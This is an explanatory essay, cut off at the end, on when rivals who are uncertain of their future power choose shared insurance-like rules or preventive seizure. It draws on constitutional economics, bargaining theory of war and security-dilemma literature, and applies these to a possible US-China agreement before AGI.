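# When uncertainty about future rank leads to seizing power instead of agreeing on fair rules

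## Why the same uncertainty can favour shared rules or seizure

People who write a constitution, negotiate a treaty or set the rules of a new industry often do not know which of them will end up strong and which weak. Many economists and political philosophers regard this ignorance as useful. People who cannot foresee their own rank, meaning their place in the order of power after a contest or transition, have a selfish reason to accept rules that protect the weak, because they may end up weak themselves. Such rules work like insurance, in that each side gives up part of what it would gain by winning to avoid ruin if it loses.

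Scholars of war and government have concluded that the same fear can also lead to seizure, which means using a present advantage to secure a position before it is lost. A state that expects to fall behind may attack while it is still ahead. A company with a temporary lead may use it to shut out competitors for good. A governing party that expects to lose office may strengthen the courts that will protect it in opposition, but it may also choose seizure and rewrite the electoral law so that it never has to leave.

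The disagreement matters for the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, because the competing states and companies do not know who will win either. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its paper *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hopeful scenario in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while both are still unsure which of them would dominate without a deal. Fear of losing gives each government a reason to sign, but it could also lead either one to spend the same period getting ahead.

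### The insurance argument, premise by premise

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the argument its classic form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of how a self-interested person would choose rules for collective decisions. They separate the choice of rules, which they call constitutional, from the choices people later make under those rules. Most voters know roughly what they stand to gain or lose from a vote on this year's taxes, which is a choice made under existing rules. It is harder for them to predict how they would fare under a rule that sets how large a majority every future tax will need.

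The argument has four premises. The person choosing a rule pursues her own interest. She cannot predict her role in the long series of decisions the rule will govern, so she expects to be sometimes in the winning coalition and sometimes in the losing one. The rule, once adopted, stays in force. And nobody can adopt it without everyone else's agreement. She therefore does best for herself by supporting the rule that would serve a person placed at random in the group. People may still disagree about how a given rule would work in practice, but discussion can narrow these differences of opinion. Buchanan and Tullock remark that a purely selfish person and a purely altruistic one may behave identically when choosing rules in this way.

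Buchanan and Tullock also worked out when a rational person would hold out for a partisan rule instead of the generally efficient one. She would need to know which issues will arise, how the efficient rule would settle them, that some of those outcomes would hurt her, and that another rule would do better on those issues. Her gains there would have to exceed her losses from the partisan rule on everything else, and the others would have to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock concede that the conditions about particular issues often hold, but they argue that hardly anybody can foresee enough to be confident of a net gain, and that the others will withhold their consent in any case.

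Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan developed the idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) as the "veil of uncertainty", people's real inability to foresee how a lasting rule will affect them. This uncertainty grows as a rule becomes more general and more permanent. A dairy farmer knows that a cut in milk price supports will cost him money, and he will probably fight it. He is much less sure how a rule ending political interference in all prices would affect him, and he might favour it. Brennan and Buchanan add that uncertain people avoid arrangements that could be disastrous for them. Their example is a lottery that picks one citizen to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen has the same chance of winning, yet almost everybody would reject it, because the harm an arbitrary jailer could do far outweighs the expected gain from holding the post.

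Buchanan and Tullock, who founded the theory, acknowledged a limit to it. They held that members of a dominant group already in power would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that give the less fortunate an equal part in government. They thought their analysis had little relevance to a society split into fixed classes or ethnic blocs, one of which starts with a clear advantage. Some mobility between groups is enough to make the analysis relevant again, because coalitions then tend to be temporary. This leaves an intermediate case, in which rivals are not dominant, do not know whether they ever will be, and could act to become dominant.

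### Real and imagined veils

Many readers know the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose "veil of ignorance" is imaginary and hides much more than Buchanan's uncertainty does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, Rawls imagines parties who choose principles of justice without knowing their class, wealth, race, gender, talents, values or the history of their society. They keep only general knowledge of subjects such as economics and psychology. Nobody has to have been in this position, because it is a thought experiment for working out what fairness requires. Buchanan's chooser, by contrast, knows who she is and what she owns, and is uncertain only about how she will fare in the future.

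The difference matters most when one party could hurt another. Rawls objected to John Locke's version of the social contract because its parties know their circumstances, so the rich and powerful can use their "threat advantage" to extract favourable terms from everyone else. Rawls thought the likely result was a state in which only men who own property have political rights. Behind Rawls's veil, the parties do not know their circumstances, so they cannot use this advantage. They also choose from a list of conceptions of justice that does not include taking power by force. In reality, parties who are uncertain about their future rank can still know their present power and use force. Two governments may have no idea which of them will lead in twenty years and still know a good deal about what weapons each has today.

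Real uncertainty about future rank also fades. As people learn where they are likely to stand, they have less reason to insure against a low rank, and those who now expect to win will want to reopen the terms. This is why advocates of early AI agreements want them made soon. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion (a sharp acceleration of progress once AI systems do much of the work of AI research) may be the last period of shared ignorance about some long-lasting outcomes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the measures that are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

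Agreeing in haste is also risky, so Forethought would add safeguards. The parties would have to show that they understand the deal, they could stake only a limited fraction of future resources, and deals that were clearly misconceived at the time could be voided. These precautions are sensible, but they conflict with the permanence that Brennan and Buchanan rely on, because the eventual winner will have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was misconceived.

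### How constitutional designers create uncertainty

Drafters of constitutions can change how much uncertainty decision-makers face. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, uses the term "veil rule" for a rule that curbs self-interested decisions by making the decision-maker unsure who will gain or lose. For instance, a stock market regulator may have to put her own shares in a blind trust, so that she cannot tell which decisions would help her.

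The United States Constitution contains several such rules. Legislatures may not criminalise past conduct, so they cannot pick something their enemies have already done and punish it. They also may not pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a judicial hearing, so they have to write criminal laws in general terms that might one day apply to their friends. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so a member with an unsafe seat may be voting for a pay rise that will go to the rival who replaces him. Drawing lots would create uncertainty more directly than any of these rules, but Vermeule finds hardly any use of it in constitutional law.

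Vermeule is sceptical about durability, the property Brennan and Buchanan rely on. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, George Mason urged the wealthy to protect the rights of the poor because within a few years their own descendants would be spread through the lowest classes of society. Other delegates made similar speeches. Yet in many cases the delegates pursued their own states' short-term interests, and they had to settle major questions by open bargaining. Vermeule explains that people who know what they will gain soon but can only guess at what they might lose later will rationally take the near gain if they discount the future enough. Making the distant future more uncertain gives them more reason to ignore it.

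Weak enforcement also undermines the case for shared rules, and comes close to being an argument for seizure. Vermeule considers Republicans deciding how to interpret the grounds for impeaching a Democratic president. They might choose a moderate reading for fear that Democrats will one day use the precedent against them. But if future Democrats can always explain the precedent away, moderation amounts to what Vermeule calls "unilateral disarmament", because it gives Republicans no protection.

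American constitutional practice relies more on the separation of powers than on veil rules. James Madison thought it impracticable to remove self-interest at its source, and preferred to divide power among institutions that would block one another. Vermeule treats this separation as the normal safeguard and veil rules as a supplement. He also observes that veil rules bind Congress much more than the President. He attributes this to the Framers' wish for an energetic executive, since officials who cannot see what they will gain tend to do less. If he is right, much of the restraint in a stable constitutional state comes from the difficulty of taking power, and comparatively little from uncertainty about who will hold it. Rivals with no court, legislature or stronger neighbour above them would have only that uncertainty to restrain them.

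### The option that the argument leaves out

Someone who fears losing can accept all the insurance argument's claims about self-interest and uncertainty and still decide to act before the contest ends. Such action takes three main forms.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a later, unfavourable shift in power. It differs from a preemptive attack, which one side makes because it believes the other is about to strike. Governments often prefer the word "preemptive", presumably because it suggests self-defence. The Bush administration used it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Israeli officials used it for their June 2025 attack on Iran, although stopping a country from acquiring a nuclear weapon in the future fits the definition of a preventive attack much better.

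Racing means hurrying to reach an important capability before a rival does, which often involves skipping precautions. A race can begin even if nobody wants domination. In a security dilemma, what one side does to be safe makes the other less safe. For example, one country starts a weapons programme as a precaution, and its neighbour sees a threat and starts one too.

Consolidation means using a lead to make one's position permanent and shut rivals out. It may involve no violence, as when a ruling party redraws electoral districts or a dominant firm buys up the supplies its competitors need. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals indefinitely. Such a prize undermines the insurance argument. Buchanan and Tullock's citizen expects to win some votes and lose others over a long series, so that her luck roughly evens out, but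 a contest for lasting supremacy has no later rounds in which that could happen.

The person in Buchanan and Tullock's model has none of these options, because the model requires unanimous consent. Buchanan and Tullock mention in passing that a "constitutional dictator" could adopt the rule that he alone decides everything, but they set the case aside because the others would never agree. A person who seizes power does not need their agreement. Partisan rules are a gamble because it is hard to foresee which issues will arise, but the power to decide every issue is useful whatever the issues turn out to be. Brennan and Buchanan's lottery for the post of jailer also leaves out seizure, since citizens can reject the lottery or take an equal chance in it, but none of them can rig the draw.

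### Two rivals and one prize

A constructed example shows how much the omission matters. Two rivals each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. The utility of any share is its square root, so half the prize has a utility of 0.707 and the whole prize a utility of 1. This is a standard way to express aversion to risk, because the first half of the prize adds far more utility than the second. If the rivals wait and the winner takes everything, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If they share equally under a rule that holds, each gets 0.707 for certain, so both are much better off with this insurance than with waiting.

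Now suppose one rival can also seize the prize immediately. The attempt succeeds with probability *q* and destroys a tenth of the prize. Success yields the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, and failure yields nothing.

| Option | What the rival receives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Share equally, rule fully enforced | 0.5 for certain | 0.707 |
| Wait for the winner to take all | 1 or 0, with even chances | 0.5 |
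| Share equally, rule nobody enforces | 1 or 0, with even chances | 0.5 |
| Seize now | 0.9 with probability *q*, otherwise 0 | 0.949 × *q* |

Seizure beats a fully enforced rule when 0.949 × *q* exceeds 0.707, which happens once *q* passes about 0.745. A rule that nobody enforces is worth no more than waiting, because the eventual winner will keep everything, so seizure beats it once *q* passes about 0.527. If the rule has an even chance of holding, the threshold is about 0.636. Enforcement therefore makes seizure much less attractive, and Forethought's scenario of a deal between the United States and China has to include it, partly through AI systems that let the parties bind themselves and partly through third parties.

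Risk aversion can favour either restraint or seizure, depending on whether the rule is enforced. A risk-neutral rival, whose utility equals the share she receives, seizes power when her chance of winning exceeds 0.556, whether or not the rule is enforced. A risk-averse rival needs a much higher chance before she breaks an enforced rule, but a slightly lower one is enough if the rule is not enforced. Her alternative is then a coin toss for the whole prize, and nine-tenths of the prize is worth nearly as much to her as all of it.

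The figures depend on the assumptions. If seizure destroys half the prize, it can never beat enforced sharing, because even certain success would yield only the half that the rule already provides. A rival who considers only the worst possible outcome, as Rawls would have his parties do, would also keep to the enforced rule unless seizure were certain to succeed.

The shares need not be equal, either. A rival with a 0.8 chance of seizing the prize would settle for about 58 per cent of it, and the other would do far better with the remaining 42 per cent than as the target of an attempt. In this model, some division that both sides prefer to an attempted seizure always exists in principle, although it may collapse if one side will later be able to gain by breaking it (the commitment problem). But such a division would not be an impartial rule, because the larger share reflects the threat advantage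 that Rawls designed his veil to exclude.

Buchanan, Tullock and Brennan therefore give self-interested people a good reason to prefer shared rules to waiting, but not to seizure, which they leave out of the comparison. However, uncertainty about rank is not by itself a reason to seize power. Two evenly matched rivals would each seem to have about a 50 per cent chance of success, and at those odds trying to seize the prize has an expected utility of 0.474, which is worse than waiting. How could either rival come to have a 53 per cent chance, let alone 75 per cent, when their positions look even?

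## Expected decline and the case for attacking early

Two rivals with similar long-run prospects may be unequal today because one has a larger army, a better weapon or a few years' head start. If that rival expects to lose its lead, it has a better chance of winning a fight now than later, which gives it a reason to attack even if it only wants to keep what it has. Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War this way, attributing it to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta.

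### Does the rising or the declining side attack?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski based a general theory of war on changes in power in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and all other states further down. He argued that peace is safest while satisfied states are much stronger than dissatisfied ones, contrary to the common view that evenly matched states deter each other. He thought the danger of war comes with a power transition, when a dissatisfied rising state approaches or overtakes the leader.

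Scholars who agree that such periods are dangerous disagree about which state starts the war. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019) set out the two positions in *A Theory of Power Wars*. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in 1980 that the most likely aggressor is a weaker state that has been growing stronger. Robert Gilpin thought the leading state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep its place. Dale Copeland takes a position closer to Gilpin's in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which also centres on the fears of declining states.

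Organski and Kugler's answer does not explain why a rising state would fight at parity. A state that gains strength every year will usually do better by waiting, because ten years later it could fight from superiority or collect concessions without fighting. One possible reason to fight earlier is that its share of the benefits has not kept up with its strength. In Herrera and colleagues' model, each side has some military power, which decides who wins a war, and some political power, which decides who gets what in peacetime. War becomes tempting when a side has much more military power than political power. Their example is the Houthis in Yemen, who had considerable military strength and little political representation before the civil war that began in 2014.

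The political scientists Kim and Morrow doubt that grievances of this kind can build up until they cause a major war. In their view, a rising state should demand changes whenever it expects to gain by doing so, and the leading state, which can foresee the shift in power, should grant them as they arise. They also see nothing special about parity, because a predictable shift should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the leader's capabilities.

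The rising state may also have stopped rising. Michael Beckley argued in 2023 that ambitious powers have often attacked when they realised that they would never catch their rivals without drastic action, and he counts the outbreak of the Second World War among his examples. Such a state is still weaker than the leader, but like a declining leader, it expects to be weaker tomorrow than it is today. Whether each side expects its own power to grow or decline therefore predicts who will attack better than a state's place in the pyramid does.

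### Why the rising side's promises fail

Because war harms both sides, some deal that both prefer to it should exist, as it did for the two rivals and their prize. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why reasonable governments sometimes fail to find such a deal. Sometimes they hide their strength or willingness to fight, and one of them miscalculates. He showed that they may also go to war when neither hides anything, because of a commitment problem.

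Suppose that country A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war against country B this year and will have an 80 per cent chance from next year on. A would be willing to promise B 70 per cent of whatever they are disputing permanently, and B would accept, because this is as much as it can expect from a war, without loss of life. Next year, however, A can demand 80 per cent, and B will have to give way because it would probably lose a war by then. Both governments can foresee this, so B does not believe the promise. A can offer B everything this year to make up for its later losses, but one year's benefits may not be enough, in which case B attacks.

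In this scenario, A and B agree completely about their chances, and neither needs to be greedy or to misread the other. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained enormous leverage over the United States, which depended on imported oil, but it would not have invaded the United States.

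B, like A, has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack now. But A knows that next year B will lose less by giving way than by fighting.

A concession can create the same difficulty by making the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use his stronger position to demand more. The two countries then fought a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both had wanted to avoid.

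In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same structure in models of coups and civil wars. In each, two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure a share, at some loss, and the share it can secure changes over time. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite that has lost power finds a coup worthwhile only during an economic crisis. The poor majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but it would have reason to raise them again after the crisis, so the elite stages a coup while the crisis lasts. In a model by Fearon, rebels fight while the government is weak because they expect it to recover and withdraw its concessions.

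### How much decline is enough?

These models imply a simple condition. Let *p* be the declining side's present chance of winning, *E* its expected chance in the future, and *W* the weight of all future benefits relative to the present period's. One period's benefits are worth 1, the two sides' war costs total *c* in present value, and the winner of a war keeps all benefits from then on. Both sides are risk-neutral.

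If the declining side fights now, it can expect *p*(1 + *W*) minus its own costs. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive in the present period is everything, which is worth 1. In later periods it must leave the rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting then, which is *W*(1 − *E*) minus the rival's costs. That leaves the declining side with *WE* plus the rival's costs. It prefers war when the first total is larger than the second, and the comparison simplifies to:

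*p* + *W*(*p* − *E*) > 1 + *c*

In Powell's general version, conflict is unavoidable when the expected shift in power is larger than the surplus left after each side has received what it could secure by force. This condition favors peace because it assumes the declining side gets the best terms the rival could credibly offer. In Fearon's model the rising side makes all the demands, so a smaller shift can lead to war.

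The table applies the condition to four cases in which the two sides lose a total of 0.1 by fighting, so the left-hand side must exceed 1.1 for the condition to hold.

| Present chance *p* | Expected chance *E* | Weight of the future *W* | *p* + *W*(*p* − *E*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.65 | Peace is possible |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 | 1.55 | War |
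| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | Peace is possible |

The first row shows the case of A and B, with all later years together counting as much as the present one. If the losses from fighting fall equally on both sides, B can expect 1.35 from fighting and at most 1.25 from peace. A permanent 70–30 split would give B 1.4, but A cannot be trusted to keep that deal.

In the second and third rows the decline is much smaller, from slightly better than even to slightly worse. When the future counts no more than the present, no decline would be enough to cause a war, because even a fall from 0.55 to zero would only bring the left-hand side up to 1.1. When the future counts ten times as much, any fall of more than 0.055 is enough. *W* is high when governments are patient and the benefits last a long time, so even very small declines are dangerous when the winner's gain is permanent, as some people expect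 of a decisive lead in AI.

This result depends heavily on how long war's damage lasts. The table counts the losses from fighting only once. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that fighting destroys a fraction of the benefits for good, so the total loss also grows as states give the future more weight. If the fraction is a tenth, even very patient states will tolerate a fall of 0.1 in their chance of winning, because war becomes inevitable only when the fall exceeds about 0.11. Preventing a small decline can justify fighting for a quick victory with few losses, but it takes a much larger decline to justify a war that permanently ruins what the two sides are fighting over.

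### Uncertainty and expected decline

The last row of the table, where *p* equals *E*, matters for the insurance argument. The left-hand side is then *p*, which can never exceed 1, so the condition for war cannot hold, however uncertain the future is. For example, *E* is 0.5 both for a side that is certain to keep an even chance and for a side that is equally likely to become all-powerful or helpless. Therefore only an expected decline, and not uncertainty about future rank, gives risk-neutral rivals a motive for a preventive attack.

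Risk aversion does not create the motive to attack early either, because war is an all-or-nothing gamble. The risk-averse rival in the earlier example was ready to seize an unprotected prize with a 53 per cent chance of winning, but not with a 50 per cent chance.

Research on political parties fits this deduction. Rui de Figueiredo, whose work Powell discusses, studied when parties in office make their policies hard to reverse, even if this makes the policies less effective. He found that they do so mainly when they face little uncertainty about the future, because a party that rarely wins but now holds office can be fairly sure that it will soon be out again.

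If the rival that is ahead today has no idea who will be stronger in the long run, it should put its future chance at about one half, which is a decline. With a present chance of 0.7, the condition for war holds as soon as the future counts more than twice as much as the present. With a present chance of 0.55, the future has to count more than eleven times as much. The veil of uncertainty therefore gives evenly matched rivals no reason to attack early, but if one is ahead, it should expect that its advantage will probably shrink, and the follower should wait.

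Powell describes another reason why a state might attack to remove a threat, even if relative power is not changing. If the state has to keep paying for large forces to deter an attack, this spending may eventually exceed the expected cost of a war that would remove the danger. The condition above leaves out such spending, so it understates the case for war between rivals who can stay safe only by arming heavily.

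### Decline that takes decades

Most of these models involve a large shift in power from one period to the next. Such a shift can happen when a party loses its majority or a government recovers from a crisis, but it is harder to see in the case that interested Organski, where one country's economy grows a little faster than another's for decades. Powell suggests that these slower shifts may be too small to cause war through the commitment problem, though he admits that realistic numbers are hard to find for such simple models.

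Colin Krainin (2017) showed that slow shifts in power can still lead to war if they go on long enough. The rising side can wait until it has finished growing before making its demands, so a patient rival has to consider its own total decline, not just one year's change.

Suppose the leading state's chance of winning a war is 0.6 and will fall by one percentage point a year for thirty years, to 0.3. War would permanently deprive each side of 2.5 per cent of all the benefits. The yearly change is far smaller than the two sides' combined loss from war, so an adviser who looked only at next year would see no danger. But if both sides value each year's benefits 1 per cent less than the previous year's, the leader can expect 57.5 per cent of the total value from war and at most about 50 per cent from peace, even if the rising state takes nothing for thirty years before using its new strength. If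 both sides discount by 5 per cent a year, the most the leader could get from peace rises to 62.5 per cent, and it no longer has to fight.

Impatience therefore reduces the risk of an early attack. Leaders who think mainly about the next election have much less reason to start a war over the balance of power in 2060 than leaders who think in generations.

### Can states bargain over power itself?

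These arguments assume that the rising side cannot limit its own rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states regularly negotiate over weapons, bases and territory. A rising state could give up some of its future strength now, and its rival would then not need to trust its promises, because the rising state would lack the means to break them. Fearon had suggested this possibility, and Chadefaux proved it for a two-period model, in which war never occurs if the two sides can freely divide the sources of military power as well as the benefits. The result holds however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

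He also gives historical examples. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After Catherine II's victories over the Ottomans in 1769, Austria feared that Russia would become too strong, and the partition of Poland gave Austria territory as compensation. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up its plan to build the world's strongest fleet when it was about to overtake Britain at sea. The agreement involved destroying fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany were among the countries that placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could monitor production and impose fines. West Germany's economy could keep growing, but the country would have had difficulty rearming in secret.

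These cases show that governments do bargain over power. They are weaker evidence that bargaining prevented wars, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Britain and the United States had other reasons not to fight in the 1920s, including the losses a war would have brought.

Chadefaux also explains that such bargains fail when the power at issue cannot be handed over. A state can scrap a battleship, but it cannot give away its officers' experience or its troops' morale. He thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because these qualities count for little without material resources, which a state can give up. This argument is persuasive for navies, but less so for contests in which knowledge is the main source of power.

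Other kinds of power change only in large steps. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and there may be no partial concession that reassures its rival without leaving the country exposed. Economic growth raises a different problem, because the same money can raise living standards or buy weapons. Chadefaux remarks that China might not be willing to slow its economy simply to reassure its neighbours.

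A bargain can also fail if the two sides value the future differently. A patient rising state can make concessions today because its growing power will let it recover them later. An impatient one will not, and a patient rival in decline will then prefer to fight. Chadefaux speculates that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, assuming autocrats are more patient, but he concedes that patience is very hard to measure. Third parties make bargaining harder still, because the weapons a state gives up to satisfy one neighbour may be the ones it needs against another.

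The objection implies that the size of a shift in power matters less than whether the rising side can give up some of its future strength in a way the other side can see and rely on.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from history

Laboratory experiments can separate expected decline from everything else that happens before a war. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) had participants divide a resource for real money while their bargaining strength changed over time, and varied the probability that the interaction would continue. The more likely it was to continue, the more often bargaining broke down and wasted part of the resource, which is what one would expect if a longer future makes a coming loss of strength more damaging. In many other experiments on cooperation, people behave better when they expect to meet again, because they can reward and punish each other.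 Tingley's result supports the role of *W* in the condition above, though risking some earnings in an experiment is very different from a government risking a war.

The best-known historical count is much less informative. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or three-quarters, ended in war. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48 and 93 per cent, even if they were a random sample. They are not, because someone had to decide which rivalries counted as transitions and when each one began and ended.

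The wider literature on power transitions has a similar weakness. Xinru Ma and David Kang (2024) found that nearly all the cases scholars study come from Europe after the 1820s. They found no article in the leading journals on an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. They conclude that this narrow set of cases has led people to overestimate how often transitions cause war. Chadefaux's argument also suggests that peaceful outcomes are undercounted. If some states hold back to avoid provoking a stronger rival, or negotiate a settlement early, the dangerous shift never takes place and no historian records it as a peaceful transition.

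A list of wars also does not show why states fought them. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argue that power-transition theorists have rarely used historical evidence to show that leaders acted from the motives the theory assumes. A war that breaks out during a transition may have begun with a preventive attack by the dominant state, an overconfident challenge by the rising state, or a quarrel that had little to do with the transition.

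Lee's *Power Shifts, Strategy and War* examines fourteen power shifts among great powers to find out why only some led to war. Lee attributes the difference mainly to the declining state's military strategy, particularly whether it planned a war of manoeuvre or one of attrition. This fits the condition for war, because a general who can promise a quick victory by manoeuvre raises the estimated chance of success and lowers the expected losses. If he can offer only years of attrition, his government has good reason to live with decline.

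The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In the case of the First World War, the preventive motive is well documented. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support the Slavs in the Balkans, endangering Austria's multinational empire. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

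Even so, he does not think that fear of decline caused the war by itself. At the start of the July crisis, the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and a government that had already decided on a preventive attack would be unlikely to hope for that. Fear of Russia's growth made the Germans more willing to risk war, but misjudgements about who would fight were also a major cause.

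Better information can make war more likely, as it did before the Second World War. Through the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler, partly because they did not know how much it would take to satisfy him. As British leaders learned more, they became surer that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy, and readier to fight him. Powell argues that the war did not result from Britain and France misjudging Hitler's demands and offering slightly too little.

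## First-move advantage and mutual fear

Two rivals may be equally strong, and expect to stay so, yet each may have a better than even chance of winning if it attacks first. A surprise raid can destroy aircraft on the ground or cut off an army before it has assembled. This first-move advantage explains how both sides in an even contest can think that seizure would probably succeed. In the earlier example, seizing the prize beats an unenforced rule if the chance of success is above 0.527, and beats an enforced rule if it is above 0.745. If moving first raises a rival's chance from 0.5 to 0.6, seizure becomes the better choice when nobody enforces the rule, but not when the rule is enforced.

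### When no deal is stable

Fearon compares rivals who could gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because a gunslinger killed by a broken promise cannot retaliate.

He turns the story into a condition. Let *p*f be country A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*s its chance if country B does. No division of the disputed benefits is stable when the gap between them exceeds the total costs of war:

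*p*f − *p*s > *C*A + *C*B

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. A can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.55. B is in the same position. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. If both attack at once, each can expect only 0.45. Both would therefore prefer an equal split to the war they are likely to get, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

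If war costs each side 0.15, either side will stay peaceful for a share of at least 0.45, so any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Without the first-move advantage, the range would run from 0.35 to 0.65. Fearon thinks this narrowing matters more in practice than the extreme case in which no stable deal exists. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but he finds none who reasoned that one side would attack whatever settlement the diplomats reached. They had all lived at peace with the same weapons until that month. The military case for striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and it competed with political reasons for letting the other side start. However, so few settlements were acceptable to both sides that a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit them to war.

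The condition applies only when attacking improves the odds of winning. If attackers merely suffer smaller losses than defenders, the range of stable deals narrows but no commitment problem arises. New weapons may also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. A state that cares mainly about survival may then become more cautious.

Powell connects first-move advantage with expected decline. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Two evenly matched rivals can therefore both face a decline, because each loses its advantage by waiting. In his model, war destroys a fraction of the benefits. If a state has a 0.6 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.4 chance when its rival does, no stable deal exists if that fraction is less than a sixth.

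In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that even a large first-strike advantage is not enough to cause war. The victim could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long and ruinous fight, but the attacker knows that once the attack has happened, the victim will also want to settle quickly. In their model, war is a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. As the fighting uses up resources, there is less to gain by continuing, and the two sides can eventually make threats that keep a settlement in place. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total military victory, which is hard to explain if war is a single gamble for everything.

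### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may shoot first to avoid being shot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

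Schelling had trouble showing that rational people's fear of each other could build until they attacked. If both sides know how tempted the other is to strike first, and each allows for a small chance that the other will attack irrationally, that chance is either large enough to make both attack or too small to make either do so. It does not grow as each side reasons about what the other is thinking. Fearon notes that Powell later denied that fear spirals in this way between rational adversaries. Other economists have since derived such a spiral by assuming that each side is unsure how tempted the other is.

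### The security dilemma

Rivals can also fall into a security dilemma even if neither plans to attack. In this situation, one side's precautions make the other less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A rough test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The other is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is easier with fixed fortresses than with tank divisions because tanks can be used to repel an invasion or lead one.

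| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell them apart** | The most dangerous case: a state can protect itself only by threatening others | The dilemma remains, but states can become secure without endangering each other much |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but aggression pays and defence is expensive | The safest case: peaceful states buy defences, and aggressors give themselves away |

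Leaders act on what they believe about these variables, and they can be wrong. Most European generals in 1914 thought that attack had the advantage, and they learned in the trenches that it did not.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, credits Jervis with a more coherent version of the older idea that offensive technology fosters war. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, question whether an offensive advantage always leaves states worse off. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger than offence, because modest forces are enough to deter an attack. As attacking becomes easier, their welfare falls and then rises again.

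### How much trust restraint requires

Fear can prevent cooperation even when both sides prefer it to any other outcome. Suppose two rivals must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to show restraint or grab an advantage. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, the one who grabs gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

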